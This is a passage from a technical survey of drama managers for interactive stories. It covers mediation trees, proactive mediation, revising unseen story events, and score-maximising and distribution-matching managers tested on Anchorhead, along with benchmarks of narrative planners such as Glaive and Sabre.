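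Each of these plans is as readable as the original and reaches the state the author required. However, a learner may end up in an exercise about a sniper when the author wrote one about a dud bomb. The repairs also change what the exercise teaches. A learner who sees through Hasan and stops him has learned what the first half of the scenario was meant to teach, but the director produces the chaos anyway. The plan is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether good judgement should make a difference. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked the teaching value of the original scenario or any of the branches. They also report that users sometimes found the repeated bomb plots absurd or frustrating.

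The repetition occurred because the director was deliberately designed to favor the simplest repair, on the assumption that it would stay closest to the author's story. A second bomb did change the fewest steps, but the director had no way to assess whether it stayed close to what the author intended.

### How many plans would an author have to read?

Like Zocalo, the director planned before play began. For every plan, it found the points at which the player could break a link and generated a replacement plan for each, then did the same for the replacements. This produced a tree of plans, called a *mediation tree* or *contingency tree*. During play, the director only had to move to the branch for the link the player had broken. Sometimes the player had already changed something that made no difference to the old plan but would spoil the new one. The director then moved further down the tree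 until it found a plan that fit the current world state.

Robertson and Young cite a 2006 proof that mediation trees can express any branching story that has no loops. To convert a story into a mediation tree, the proof first gives each path its own copy of any scene it shares with another path. One path from beginning to end then becomes the main plan. Each choice that leads off this path becomes an exceptional action, and the path it leads to becomes a replacement plan. Repeating this for the replacement plans eventually covers the whole story. The proof doesn't establish that a planner with an author's goals and domain model would generate the branches the author would have written.

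The trees grow quickly. Suppose a story has n steps, and before each one the player can make any of m exceptional actions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a departure takes the place of one step and that the replacement plan is exactly as long as what remained. Before each step, the player then has m + 1 options, which are to stay with the current plan or to leave it in one of m ways. Each sequence of options leads to a different plan, so the tree contains

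(m + 1)ⁿ

plans, including the original. With one possible departure before each step, a six-step story needs 64 plans and a twelve-step story needs 4,096. With two, the numbers are 729 and 531,441. Doubling the length of the story squares the number of plans.

A designer can reduce the number of plans by limiting how many times a player may depart. If the limit is k, the number of plans is the sum of C(n, i) × mⁱ for i from 0 to k, where n is the number of steps, m is the number of possible departures per step, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of n. With a limit of five, the twelve-step story with two departures per step needs 35,313 plans instead of 531,441.

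Riedl and colleagues set a depth limit of five for IN-TALE's tree and used a simple model of the player to concentrate on likely departures. The tree still had more than 2,000 plans, though they describe the scenario as a small test case. On average, the player could interfere with each plan in 2.87 ways. If the departures had been spread evenly across the plans, the tree would have had only about 300 plans, so they must have been spread very unevenly.

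This approach is attractive because the author supplies only one story and a reusable domain model, and the planner writes the branches. But anyone who wants to know what the system might do still has to read those branches. Reading 2,000 plans at a minute each would take more than 33 hours. Riedl and colleagues say that most of their plans differed from one another in only one or two details, so an important difference would be easy to overlook. In practice, an author can approve the original plan and the rules for repairing it, but has to trust the planner with the branches.

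Other designs remove the tree, which leaves the author even less to check in advance. In *Gameplay as On-Line Mediation Search*, Robertson and Young show how a manager can search for plans during play. In *Narrative Mediation as Probabilistic Planning* (2017), they make the player's freedom part of the planning problem. In their example, the player controls Arthur, who is standing in a wood with a rock and the sword Excalibur on the ground. The author wants Arthur to take the sword. The planner treats his choice as a single action with two equally likely outcomes, though Robertson and Young call the equal odds a placeholder for a better model of the player.

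This kind of planner produces a *policy*, a table that gives the manager's action for each state of the world, so it needs no separate process to repair the plan when the player departs from it. But a policy has no causal links, so a reader can look up what the manager will do in a given state but can't trace which later event the action is meant to make possible.

### Acting before the player does

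Mediation also responds only at the last possible moment, a weakness Harris wanted to fix. In one of his examples, a player lays siege to a castle, captures the nobleman inside and tries to kill him. The story needs him alive, so the system makes the player's sword miss repeatedly. By then, the player has put a great deal of effort into something that could not work.

His answer was *proactive mediation*, which Harris and Young (2009) later presented in a journal article with the same title as the thesis. The program, Kyudo, takes the story plan and a second plan describing what the player seems to be trying to do. It merges the two, finds the player's future steps that would break a link, and changes the story before the player reaches them.

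In Harris's test story, the player is a spy in an office building, and an accomplice gives the player a master key. The plan is for the player to search the boss's office for secret documents and for the boss to walk in. Instead, the player uses the key to get into the power room and sabotage the elevator so that the boss can't come up. Kyudo found five ways to deal with the sabotage.

| Response | What Kyudo changes | Average time |
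|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The power room door jams when the player tries it | 0.04 seconds |
| Aversion | A guard stands watch over the power room | 0.07 seconds |
| Disablement | The accomplice hands over a key that opens only the office | 0.06 seconds |
| Reordering | The accomplice waits until the boss is upstairs before handing over the key | 0.01 seconds |
| Accommodation | The sabotage succeeds and the boss takes the stairs | 1.17 seconds |

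The first four responses all block the player's scheme. They are probably less annoying than a sword that keeps missing, but they restrict the player more because they remove an option before the player tries it. A player who receives the office key never learns that there was a master key. The author gets an orderly plan in which every step has its links and nothing looks like an override.

Accommodation was the only response that let the sabotage work, and it took more than sixteen times as long as any other response. It also left a gap in the story, since the boss has no apparent reason to take the stairs. Harris suggested combining Kyudo with a planner that gives characters intentions, which would have to include a reason for the boss's choice.

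All this depends on guessing correctly what the player intends to do. Kyudo took the guess as an input, and Harris left connecting a program that could supply it to future work. His test therefore can't show how often Kyudo would obstruct players who had no harmful plan. The timings come from three trials of a single scenario. Harris's view that harmful plans are relatively rare rests on what he calls preliminary consideration, and he doesn't report how often players broke a plan or how often the system overrode them. Riedl and colleagues don't report these rates for the Automated Story Director either. The evidence shows that these methods can repair a plan, but it doesn't show how often players would encounter the repairs.

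### Changing what the player has not seen

Kyudo could also change the world directly, for instance by locking a door without sending a character to do it. Harris warned that this could look absurd, as when a player opens a book and it immediately closes itself. He advised authors to allow such changes only when the player couldn't see them happen.

Robertson and Young turned this precaution into a way to repair the plan. Their system treats a past event as settled only if the player has observed it or its results. They compare this to the film *Clue*, whose makers shot three endings with different murderers.

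The author supplies rules about what characters notice. In the basic set, characters observe everything at their current location, including what others there are doing. The system works through every order in which the plan's steps could happen and marks the steps the player's character might witness. It also marks effects the player might come across later without having seen the cause. When the player breaks the plan, the planner can replace earlier steps that the player didn't observe. The new steps must also have happened out of the player's sight, and the new history must still account for everything the player has seen.

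Suppose the hunter shoots the wolf in the wood without having visited the cottage, and the author's island requires only that something swallow Granny. The planner can decide that Grendel reached the cottage that morning and has already eaten her. The shot succeeds, no fairy has to appear, and the island is still satisfied.

Revising the past this way makes the plan an unreliable record of what happened. An ordinary accommodation changes only what happens after the player departs from the plan. Here, the manager acted first on a plan in which Granny was safe at home all morning, then on one in which Grendel eats her. Somebody reconstructing the session would need both plans and the time of the switch, and the revision is visible only if the system keeps the old plan.

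The 2020 paper by Robertson and colleagues extends the idea from past events to the rules of the world. The story's author supplies several versions of the domain model's actions. If the player's action would put the goal out of reach under the current version, the manager searches for another version under which everything the player has observed would still have happened in the same way and the goal is reachable again. In their example, the player is an injured mercenary who got a magic potion from a mysterious merchant, but the story's author wants a possible love interest to win the player's trust by providing one. If the player has never seen the merchant's potion work, the manager could use a suitable version of the rules to make it useless.

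Robertson and colleagues distinguish this from intervention because the world remains consistent from the player's point of view. That distinction matters less to an overseer, because the manager has still arranged for the player to drink a potion that fails when it would have worked under the rules in force a moment earlier. In the earlier systems, an author could read the domain model as a fixed statement of what was possible in the story. Here there are several domain models, and which one applies can depend on what the player does.

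Fisher, Siler and Ware use the same approach to unobserved facts in a simulation for training police officers. Their manager can leave some features of the situation undecided at the start and settle them during play to reach its target ending, as long as the result fits what the trainee has seen. It hardly matters when the program decides who did it in a murder mystery, but an instructor reviewing a training session might fault a trainee for failing to anticipate something the program had not yet decided when the trainee acted.

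## Did managers that maximised a score do what the author meant?

The Oz Project's manager scored stories with a formula instead of repairing a plan. Joseph Bates proposed it in 1992, and Peter Weyhrauch built it for his 1997 doctoral dissertation. Researchers called this approach *search-based drama management*. Later versions kept the formula but replaced the search, so the name was broadened to *declarative optimisation-based drama management*. It is declarative because the author describes a good experience and the program works out how to produce one.

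A drama manager that maximises a score may fail to produce high-scoring experiences. It may also produce them and still disappoint the author, because the scoring formula doesn't capture what the author wanted. Researchers found both problems with the same story.

### What the author writes

*Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) models one day of a text adventure by Michael Gentry in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The player has just arrived in the town of Anchorhead, where her husband has inherited a mansion. Two subplots each lead to a possible ending. In one, she finds a puzzle box in a safe, a shopkeeper opens it for her, and the lens inside lets her see an evil god approaching Earth on a comet. In the other, a homeless man who knows the family's history gradually reveals its worst secret.

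The author first lists the plot points and states which must come before which. For instance, the player can't open the safe before finding both the safe and its combination. These constraints rule out only orders that are impossible in the game world, so they still allow orders that would make a dull story.

The author also gives the manager a set of actions. It can *cause* a plot point, for example by having the homeless man volunteer information about his past. It can *deny* one, for instance by replacing the bookcase that hides the safe with an ordinary one before the player finds it. If the denial is temporary, a matching action can *re-enable* the plot point, perhaps by putting the safe in a place the player hasn't visited. A *hint* makes a plot point more likely but leaves the player free to ignore it. The manager can also end the game or do nothing.

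Last, the author writes the evaluation function. For Anchorhead, it combined seven features, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Feature | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Location flow | Successive plot points happen in the same place |
| Thought flow | Successive plot points concern the same matter, such as the safe |
| Motivation | Earlier plot points give the player a reason for later ones |
| Plot mixing | The early part of the story draws on both subplots |
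| Plot homing | The later part keeps to one subplot |
| Choices | Many different plot points could have come next |
| Manipulativity | The manager avoids interventions that the player is likely to notice |

If h is a finished story, including the manager's actions, its score is

E(h) = w₁f₁(h) + w₂f₂(h) + … + w₇f₇(h),

where each f is a feature and each w is the weight the author gives it. The first five features rate the story and the last two rate the manager's effect on it. Nelson and Mateas explained why they needed the choices feature. Without it, a manager that could deny many plot points would make the best-scoring story the only possible one, which would defeat the purpose of letting anyone play.

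### Looking ahead

The manager looks ahead much as a chess program does, but a chess program judges each move by the opponent's most damaging reply. The manager averages over the player's possible replies instead, because a player isn't trying to ruin the story. This method is called *expectimax* because it takes the maximum over the manager's moves and the expected value over the player's.

Let V(h) be the value of a story so far, h. If the story is over, V(h) = E(h). Otherwise,

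V(h) = maxₐ Σₚ P(p | h, a) × V(h, a, p),

where a is an action open to the manager, p is a plot point that could come next, and (h, a, p) is the story extended by both. The probability P comes from a model of the player. In the usual model, every possible plot point is equally likely, except that a hint multiplies the weight of the one it refers to. The manager then divides each weight by the total, as Roberts and Isbell describe.

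As a simplified example, suppose three plot points remain and can happen in any order: finding the safe, finding its combination and finding the magic shop. The player earns a score of 1 if the safe and the combination come one after the other, and 0 if the shop comes between them. The manager can only give a hint, which makes its plot point three times as likely as any other and subtracts 0.1 from the score, or cause a plot point, which subtracts 0.4.

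The calculation works backwards from the second decision. If the player has found the safe, the manager wants the combination to come next.

| Manager's action | Chance that the combination comes next | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Hint at the combination | 3/4 | 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 |
| Cause the player to find it | 1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The hint is best, so this position is worth 0.65. The position is worth the same if the player finds the combination first. If the player finds the shop first, the other two plot points must come together, and the position is worth 1.

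If the manager does nothing at its first decision, each plot point has a one-in-three chance of coming first, so the expected score is (0.65 + 0.65 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77. Hinting at the shop raises the shop's chance to 3/5 and gives an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.76. Causing the player to find the shop gives 0.6. The manager therefore waits, and hints later only if necessary.

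If the author lowers the penalty for causing a plot point from 0.4 to 0.3, causing the player to find the combination scores 0.7, more than the hint. The manager still waits at the first decision, but it now forces the second event instead of hinting at it. An author could easily read both versions of the formula without guessing that a change of 0.1 would have this effect.

In a real story, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so the manager can't examine them all. Weyhrauch's practical method, SAS+, looked a few moves ahead, sampled possible continuations from there, and averaged their scores. The sampled continuations included no further actions by the manager except lifting temporary denials. In the example, a search that looked one move ahead would value finding the safe first at 0.5 instead of 0.65, because it would leave out the hint the manager could give later.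 Waiting would then seem to be worth about 0.67 and an immediate hint at the shop 0.7, so the manager would hint too early.

### From Tea for Three to Anchorhead

Researchers tested these managers by simulating many stories without a manager and others with one, then comparing the scores. They usually reported the result as a percentile. An average managed story at the 70th percentile scores higher than 70% of unmanaged stories.

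Weyhrauch's test story was Tea for Three, a simplified version of the text adventure Deadline. Looking only one move ahead, SAS+ produced stories whose average score was at the 97th percentile. A full search, which he made possible by storing results in a table of about 2.7 million entries, did only slightly better, reaching the 99th.

Nelson and Mateas found that this success didn't carry over to Anchorhead, where the manager still improved the stories, but by much less. With two seconds for each decision and a simulated player who ignored hints, the average score was at the 64th percentile and the median at the 59th. When the simulated player responded to hints as the manager expected, the average stayed at the 64th and the median rose only to the 63rd.

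The search might have been poor, or the author might have given the manager too little to work with. To find out which, Nelson and Mateas gave the manager "synthetic" actions that could cause, temporarily deny or re-enable every plot point, although the game could not plausibly have carried out many of them. With these actions, the manager produced worse stories than no manager at all. It could always have chosen to do nothing, so a thorough search could not have produced that result. The manager's objective was readable, but the manager wasn't pursuing it successfully, so an author who knew the formula would still have been wrong about its behaviour.

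The shortcut probably most weakened actions that work in pairs. Temporarily denying a plot point often helps only if the manager re-enables it at a good moment, and SAS+ did not plan the re-enabling.

Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, moved the work to before the game began. In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves by trial and error. Their program ran thousands of simulated games and trained a neural network to estimate how well any unfinished story would score. During play, the manager chose whichever action led to the highest estimate. They also tried a training method in which the simulated player used the manager's estimates to work against it in some games and help it in others.

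| Method | Tea for Three, average percentile | One Anchorhead subplot, average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| SAS+ search | 96.3 | 42.5 |
| Standard learning | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| Learning with the helpful or hostile player | 91.3 | 82.8 |

Without a manager, the scores for the Anchorhead subplot fell into three clusters, which suggests that a few moments in the story largely determined how it would turn out. All three remained under search. Standard learning almost eliminated the lowest cluster, and the second training method produced a single cluster near the top.

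On the larger version of Anchorhead, with both subplots, none of the methods did particularly well with the actions the author had written. Nelson and colleagues then tried synthetic actions again, this time with a hint for every plot point. The learned manager now scored consistently well, while search still did poorly. They took this as some evidence, though not proof, that the authored actions had been too weak. If so, the manager could have failed to do what the author wanted even with exactly the right formula, because the author had not given it the actions it needed to score well.

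Learning also made the manager harder to inspect. The author could still read the formula, but the manager made each decision using a neural network's estimates, which don't come with reasons.

### The same good story every time

Nelson and colleagues examined the plots that the learned manager produced with synthetic actions and found them "nearly all identical". The manager had found a very small range of good stories and made them happen every time. The problem did not show in the scores, which formed the narrow peak at the high end that the researchers had asked for.

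Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs*, argued that the problem was the goal of maximising a score. A manager fully achieves that goal if it guides every player to the same excellent story. Stories vary only because players do things the manager can't control, so a more powerful manager produces less variety.

They proposed that the author should specify how often each story ought to happen, and that the manager should try to match those frequencies over many plays. They called this a *targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process*, or TTD-MDP. A Markov decision process is a standard way of describing a series of choices with uncertain results, and a trajectory is a sequence of events, in this case a whole or partial story. The manager needs a probability for each of its actions after each partial story t. It finds them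 by solving

P(t′ | t) = Σₐ P(t′ | a, t) × π(a | t)

for every story t′ that extends t by one event. The left side is how often the author wants t′ to follow t. P(t′ | a, t) is how often it follows if the manager takes action a, and π(a | t) is how often the manager should take that action.

Suppose the author wants half of all players to reach the comet ending and half to reach the family secret. If the manager does nothing, 80% of players will reach the comet ending. If it hints at the family secret, 30% will. Let x be the chance that the manager does nothing. Then 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.4, and the manager should do nothing in 40% of games and hint in 60%.

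Some targets are impossible. If the author wanted only 10% of players to reach the comet, no mixture of these two actions would work, because each leads more than 10% of players there. The equation would give one action a negative probability. Roberts and colleagues set negative probabilities to zero and rescaled the rest, so the manager would always hint and 30% of players would reach the comet.

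The Anchorhead experiment used 29 plot points and 90 manager actions. It used the evaluation function to set a target for how often each story should occur: stories scoring below 0.55 should never happen, and better stories should be somewhat more common than acceptable ones. The tree of all possible stories was far too large to build, so the experiment built a tree from a sample of them, and the manager needed a fallback for when players left that tree. When the fallback was to do nothing, poor stories were more common than with no manager. When the fallback was SAS+, virtually no story scored below 0.55, and the rest were well spread above it. Reinforcement learning produced many stories with scores at the top of the range, but they were the same few stories repeated.

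Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that authors might find it difficult to write down a distribution, and that an evaluation function might not produce the distribution they wanted. Bhat, Roberts and colleagues improved the method in *A globally optimal algorithm for TTD-MDPs* (2007). Their algorithm provably gets as close as possible to the target distribution, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but how useful that is depends on how well the target captures what the author wanted.

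### Forcing a different story each time

Nelson and Mateas both helped write the 2006 paper on TTD-MDPs, but they rejected its main argument in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* (2008). They argued that a manager can produce a wide variety of stories and still leave the player with no influence over any of them.

The example with two endings shows why. Suppose the manager can cause plot points as well as hint at them. It could choose an ending at random before the game begins and force the player towards it. Half the players would see the comet and half would learn the family secret, which matches the author's target exactly, as the manager that uses hints also does. The target specifies how often each story should happen, but not whether the player had any part in bringing it about, so both methods score equally well.

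For Nelson and Mateas, *interactive agency* means that players who act differently should be able to get meaningfully different stories. A manager that acts at random can give different stories to a player who does the same thing twice. This can reduce agency, because some interactive stories rely on players replaying them to learn how their choices change what happens, and random interventions make that harder to learn.

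They then counted how often each manager intervened when it had the synthetic actions. The manager that maximised the score and the TTD-MDP manager, which matched a distribution, each took an average of about 15 actions in an experience of 16 plot points. Both were controlling the story almost as much as they could, though the TTD-MDP manager varied what it forced on the player.

Nelson and Mateas concluded that the problem was the evaluation function, which both managers used. Its choices feature made up 15% of the total weight. When they raised this to 50%, the average number of actions fell to about 5 for both managers.

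Nelson and Mateas also argued that critics had misunderstood the function, which was meant to rate interactive experiences. These don't necessarily share the virtues of written stories. A novel can move from place to place at every turn, but in a game this usually means that the player is wandering around, bored, between plot points, which is why a formula might reward location flow. The critics' misunderstanding was partly understandable, because the 2005 and 2006 papers often describe the function as a measure of story quality, and in Mateas's own earlier account the author derives it from an ordinary linear story. Nelson and Mateas conceded that people had sometimes used the terms loosely.

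An author can also define a target distribution by supplying a few model stories and a way to measure how far any other story is from them. Stories close to a model then become more likely. Roberts and Isbell, who describe this version, thought it might be easier for authors than writing an evaluation function, though authors might struggle to define a suitable distance. Nelson and Mateas thought it would leave the player with less agency than a target based on a good evaluation function, because the manager would push each player into one of a few model stories or a minor variant.

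However, they accepted that matching a distribution makes sense when the author's goal concerns many people or sessions. A museum guide program may need to spread visitors around the building, and a training program may need each learner to meet a certain mix of situations.

The dispute was less about algorithms than it first appeared. Nelson and Mateas showed that search and TTD-MDPs both build a tree of possible stories and work backwards from the endings, and differ mainly in what they calculate at each point. When they gave the search a minute between plot points, instead of the two seconds it had in 2005, it scored almost the same as a TTD-MDP manager with a tree of 1.5 million stories. Search had earlier done worse than having no manager, but it now worked well with the same kind of synthetic actions. This made the scoring formula the most likely cause when the manager controlled too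 much.

Roberts and colleagues were right that maximising a score doesn't by itself produce variety or protect the player's freedom. But the reweighting result contradicts their stronger claim, that an author who wants these things has to abandon maximisation. An author can include the player's freedom in the score, provided it has enough weight relative to the other terms.

### What the weight told the author

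In 2005, Nelson and Mateas foresaw that a powerful manager might leave only one possible story, and they added a feature for player freedom to the formula to prevent this. The manager still became coercive. A reader could see that the formula accounted for freedom, but could not tell that a 15% weight was too low, because that depended on how often freedom conflicted with the other six features, which actions the manager had, and how players behaved. The researchers discovered the problem by looking at finished stories and counting interventions.

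The actions available to the manager mattered as much as the weights in its scoring formula. With the actions an author had written for Anchorhead, the manager could barely improve the story, let alone control it, and Nelson and colleagues suggested that identical plots might seldom be a problem in practice. The problem appeared when the manager had actions powerful enough to raise the score effectively. An author could therefore test a formula with a weak manager, find nothing wrong, and then get very different behaviour from the same formula after giving the manager more powerful actions.

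Changing this one weight in the formula altered how two different managers behaved across all their simulated stories, in the direction the researchers intended, whereas editing a story plan changes only one story. This result is some of the clearest evidence that an author can correct a manager through an explicit objective.

The number of interventions is a crude measure of control, though, because a manager could settle everything important with five well-placed actions. The synthetic actions in this experiment included no hints, so all five would have caused, denied or re-enabled something. Nelson and Mateas also didn't report how much the stories lost on the other features in exchange for the extra freedom. Comparing total scores wouldn't show this, because changing the weight also changes what the score means.

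The choices feature is only a rough measure of freedom. It counts how many plot points could have come next, which a program can work out automatically, but it doesn't measure whether the player would care which one did. In Tea for Three, Weyhrauch had used a different feature, called *options*, based on twelve goals that a player might have. One was to talk to a character named George about a new will. That goal became active when the player found a note mentioning the will and ended when the player talked to George or could no longer do so. The feature gave higher scores to stories in which the player had many active goals near the beginning and fewer near the end. It comes closer to what people mean by a meaningful choice, but the author has to write out the goals for each story.

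The formula also scored one story at a time, so it could not penalise a manager for producing the same story for every player. Nelson and colleagues suggested adding diversity as an explicit goal, but only after they had seen the identical plots.

### A player who chooses at random

None of these experiments involved a human player. The 2005 results for Anchorhead came from 10,000 simulated stories without a manager and 100 for each managed version. The simulated player picked the next plot point at random, sometimes with a preference for whatever the manager had hinted at. The search-based manager used the same model to predict the player, so the experiments mostly tested it on a player that behaved as that model predicted.

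Human players don't always do what the manager's model predicts. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a player who finds a key. The player seems likely to unlock the door soon, but may not notice it if it is in a dark corner. Nelson and Mateas add that the usual model ignores distance, although players are much more likely to reach nearby plot points. The manager also receives no information between plot points, so it does nothing to help a player who wanders around for an hour without reaching one.

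The lack of human players matters most for the coercion dispute. A simulated player who chooses at random has no intentions for the manager to frustrate, so the fall from 15 interventions to 5 can't show whether people would feel freer, or whether they would have minded the original 15, some of which they might never have noticed. Both sides of this dispute relied on simulations, although researchers later studied Anchorhead with human players.

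Simulated testing is still common. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) reports 100 simulated sessions of Little Red Riding Hood for each of three managers. Adding a mechanism for getting the story out of dead ends lowered a manager's score for player agency from 0.44 to 0.27, because the manager took over some turns the player would otherwise have driven. The paper notes that these results still need confirmation with human players.

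## Did planning keep up as story worlds grew?

Most of the stories that researchers give their planners are not much bigger than the short version of Little Red Riding Hood, which has four characters and six steps. The main reason is the amount of computation the search requires.

### Why the search is expensive

Several experiments use a small adventure called Save Gramma. The player starts at home with one coin and must bring back a potion. A merchant at the market sells the potion and a sword for one coin each, a guard there watches for criminals, and an armed bandit waits in a camp nearby. The story ends when the player dies or gets home with the potion.

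In their 2023 paper on causally necessary actions, Ware and colleagues list what can happen first. The player, the merchant, the guard and the bandit can each set off for the crossroads. It is also possible for the guard to attack the merchant, or for the merchant to hand him the potion or the sword. That makes seven possible actions, and about as many remain possible after each one. If the number stayed at exactly seven, there would be

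7⁵ = 16,807

sequences of five events and 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of ten. A planner that could examine a million unfinished stories would get through every sequence of up to seven events, but not those of eight.

A planner such as Sabre must also find a reason for each action a character chooses. Ware and colleagues let it consider character plans of up to four actions. The action being explained comes first and up to three more can follow, so the planner may have to try 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 continuations. There are 19,607 sequences of one to five events, so explaining just the last action in each could mean examining about 7.8 million continuations. The number grows if a character's plan relies on another character, whose actions also need reasons. Differences in belief add more work because characters who see the world differently start their plans from different states.

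Researchers don't expect to find a method that avoids this growth in every case. Even without motives or beliefs, planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. All known methods need exponential time in the worst case, so researchers have looked for shortcuts that work on the stories people want to tell.

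### What the planners could solve

IPOCL, the planner that gave characters motives, took more than 12 hours to produce its Aladdin story. It generated about 1.9 million partial plans, even with penalties that Riedl and Young had written for that story. *Glaive* (Ware and Young, 2014) presented a planner that solved the same problem in 64 milliseconds without any guidance specific to the story. Its solution had 11 steps, and the search made only one wrong choice.

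Glaive searches forward from the start of the story, but considers an action only if it might serve a goal the character has at that moment. It finds these actions by working backwards from each goal and sorting them into layers. In Ware and Young's version of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Indiana Jones wants the US Army to have the Ark. Giving the army the Ark achieves this directly, so that action goes in layer 0. Digging up the Ark makes that possible, so it goes in layer 1. Glaive skips any action that appears in no layer for any current goal, because nothing later in the story could give it a motive. The layers also help estimate how many steps are left. Once Indiana has dug up the Ark, at least one more step has to follow to explain why he dug it up.

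Glaive can also reuse an explanation from one possible story in another. In one branch of the search, Indiana gives the army the Ark, which explains why he dug it up. In another, the Nazis take the Ark from him before he can hand it over. Because Glaive reuses the explanation from the first branch, Indiana still has a reason to dig up the Ark in the second, even though his plan fails.

Better computers account for little of the improvement over IPOCL. When Ware and Young replaced Glaive's heuristic with a standard one on the same machine, the planner failed on Aladdin after nearly five minutes. General-purpose planners had also improved. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues report that one was about a thousand times faster than IPOCL when working on Haslum's exact translation of the problem.

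Glaive's limits were hard to predict. Ware and Young tested it on two problems from the game *The Best Laid Plans*, with the same characters and 705 possible actions. The shortest way to win takes 10 steps, and Glaive found a solution in 0.31 seconds. The shortest way to die takes 11 steps, and Glaive failed after almost four minutes. It also failed on a heist story that needs at least 31 steps.

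Sabre modeled characters' beliefs as well as their motives, and lost much of the speed that had been gained earlier. In their 2021 tests, Ware and Siler found that it needed 14 minutes for a simplified TALE-SPIN story with two characters and 20 possible actions. It solved nine out of ten versions of the story Lovers, in 40 minutes on average. The two endings of Save Gramma took an average of 6.2 hours. Sabre was also slower because it used a general heuristic that ignored characters' motives, whereas Glaive's heuristic had taken them into account.

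By 2023, Sabre could solve a slightly different version of Save Gramma in 3.7 seconds. A new search order, in which Sabre explains each action before looking further ahead, helped somewhat. But the type of search used in 2021 now took only 19 seconds, so most of the gain came from other changes. Ware and colleagues had a faster computer, and they set tight limits on the length of the story, the length of characters' plans and the depth of nested beliefs. They chose these limits by looking at solutions they already knew, which an author who wants a new story would not have.

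Their collection has 14 test stories, with two to five characters and between 5 and 800 possible actions, counting an action separately for each combination of characters and objects. The table shows the best result for nine of the stories, with each search limited to a million nodes, or unfinished stories.

| Story | Characters | Possible actions | Longest story allowed | Nodes visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
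| Deer Hunter | 3 | 28 | 10 | 42 | 0.04 seconds |
| Raiders | 3 | 35 | 7 | 340 | 0.04 seconds |
| Save Gramma | 4 | 800 | 5 | 3,805 | 3.7 seconds |
| Lovers | 3 | 312 | 5 | 108,893 | 24 seconds |
| Hospital | 4 | 102 | 10 | 118,874 | 2.3 minutes |
| Western | 4 | 352 | 8 | 349,154 | 7.1 minutes |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 106 | 7 | 399,402 | 1.6 minutes |
| Basketball | 4 | 168 | 8 | Over 1 million | Not solved |
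| Aladdin | 5 | 282 | 11 | Over 1 million | Not solved |

Neither the number of actions nor the length of the story predicts difficulty well. Deer Hunter allows ten events and was very easy to solve, while Jailbreak allows seven and took nearly 400,000 nodes. Glaive solved Aladdin almost instantly, but Sabre failed to solve it after Ware and colleagues added beliefs.

The planners improved a great deal, but the stories hardly grew. Aladdin comes from a 2004 dissertation and was still one of the two hardest stories in the collection almost 20 years later. The 31-step heist isn't in the collection. Researchers mostly used the gains in speed for richer models of character.

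### Faster searches and shorter programs

Birchmeier and Ware (2025), in *Speeding up Narrative Planning with Causal Width Search and Pruning*, tried to stop Sabre from adding actions that its stories never use. They define an unfinished story's *causal width* as the number of its actions that have not yet served a purpose. When the player in Save Gramma walks to the crossroads, the width is 1. Walking on to the market makes the first walk necessary but adds a new unused action, so the width stays at 1. It is still 1 after the player buys the potion. Setting off for home raises it to 2, because neither the purchase nor the latest walk has served a purpose yet. Arriving home makes every action necessary, and the width falls to 0.

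Their program discards any story that exceeds a width limit or returns to an earlier state. They tested this with ten search methods, and all ten solved more problems within a million nodes and visited fewer nodes on the problems they could already solve. The newly solved problems often needed seven to nine events. Using width to decide which story to extend next, instead of which to discard, was much less reliable. It reduced the number of nodes visited on one version of Jailbreak from about 918,000 to 14,000, but raised it on Deer Hunter from about 10,000 to 349,000.

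The method has trouble with early events that serve a purpose only later. In Deer Hunter, the hero becomes hungry at the beginning, and by Birchmeier and Ware's definition this serves no purpose until he eats at the end. A story that introduces several such things early may exceed the limit, even if it uses them well later. Half of the test domains needed a limit of only 2 and none needed more than 4, but Birchmeier and Ware again worked this out from known solutions. If an author guessed too low, the planner would discard stories with more foreshadowing, and the author couldn't tell this from the plan it returned.

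Siler and Ware tried to make a planner that was easier to change. They used *answer set programming*, in which a programmer writes rules for what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. They reproduced Sabre's kind of planning with about 115 rules, few enough that a person could reasonably read them all. A single extra rule can add a requirement about what must happen along the way.

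But the solver was slow. It took 13.5 hours on Secret Agent, which Sabre solves in less than a tenth of a second, and five hours on Deer Hunter with the best settings. It solved Jailbreak in 15 seconds, slightly faster than Sabre with its default settings, but Sabre took only 0.2 seconds with its best settings. On five stories, including Aladdin and Save Gramma, the solver never started searching. It first copies each rule for every combination of specific things the rule could apply to, and these stories produced more items than it could number.

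Siler and Ware found that the solver usually worked faster when they left the starting places of characters and objects undecided, because more stories then counted as solutions. Some of these stories were poor. Jailbreak, for example, can end with the police catching the hero with contraband. When the solver could choose most of the starting places, it put the hero in front of the police with a smuggled weapon, so the story ended after one action.

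### A map of every story

A planner normally returns one story at a time, whereas a *story graph* contains every possible story. Each node is a complete state of the world, including what the characters believe, and each edge is an action that leads from one state to another. With the whole graph in memory, a drama manager can work out every consequence of a decision before the game begins.

Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning*, built a story graph for an early version of Save Gramma. This version had four characters, four places, seven types of action and nine beliefs to keep track of. The full graph was still too large to generate, so they included an action by a non-player character only if it began a plan of at most three actions that the character expected to achieve a goal. The pruned graph had 388,318,086 states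 and 1,028,110,791 edges. Building it took several days on a supercomputer with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

They then removed actions until each non-player character had at most one thing to do in any state.

| Which non-player actions the program removes | Example | States left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 388.3 million |
| Those that begin a needlessly long plan | The guard picks up a dead merchant's sword to attack the player, though he has his own | 93.6 million |
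| Those that do something the player could do | The merchant brings the medicine to the player's house | 58.2 million |
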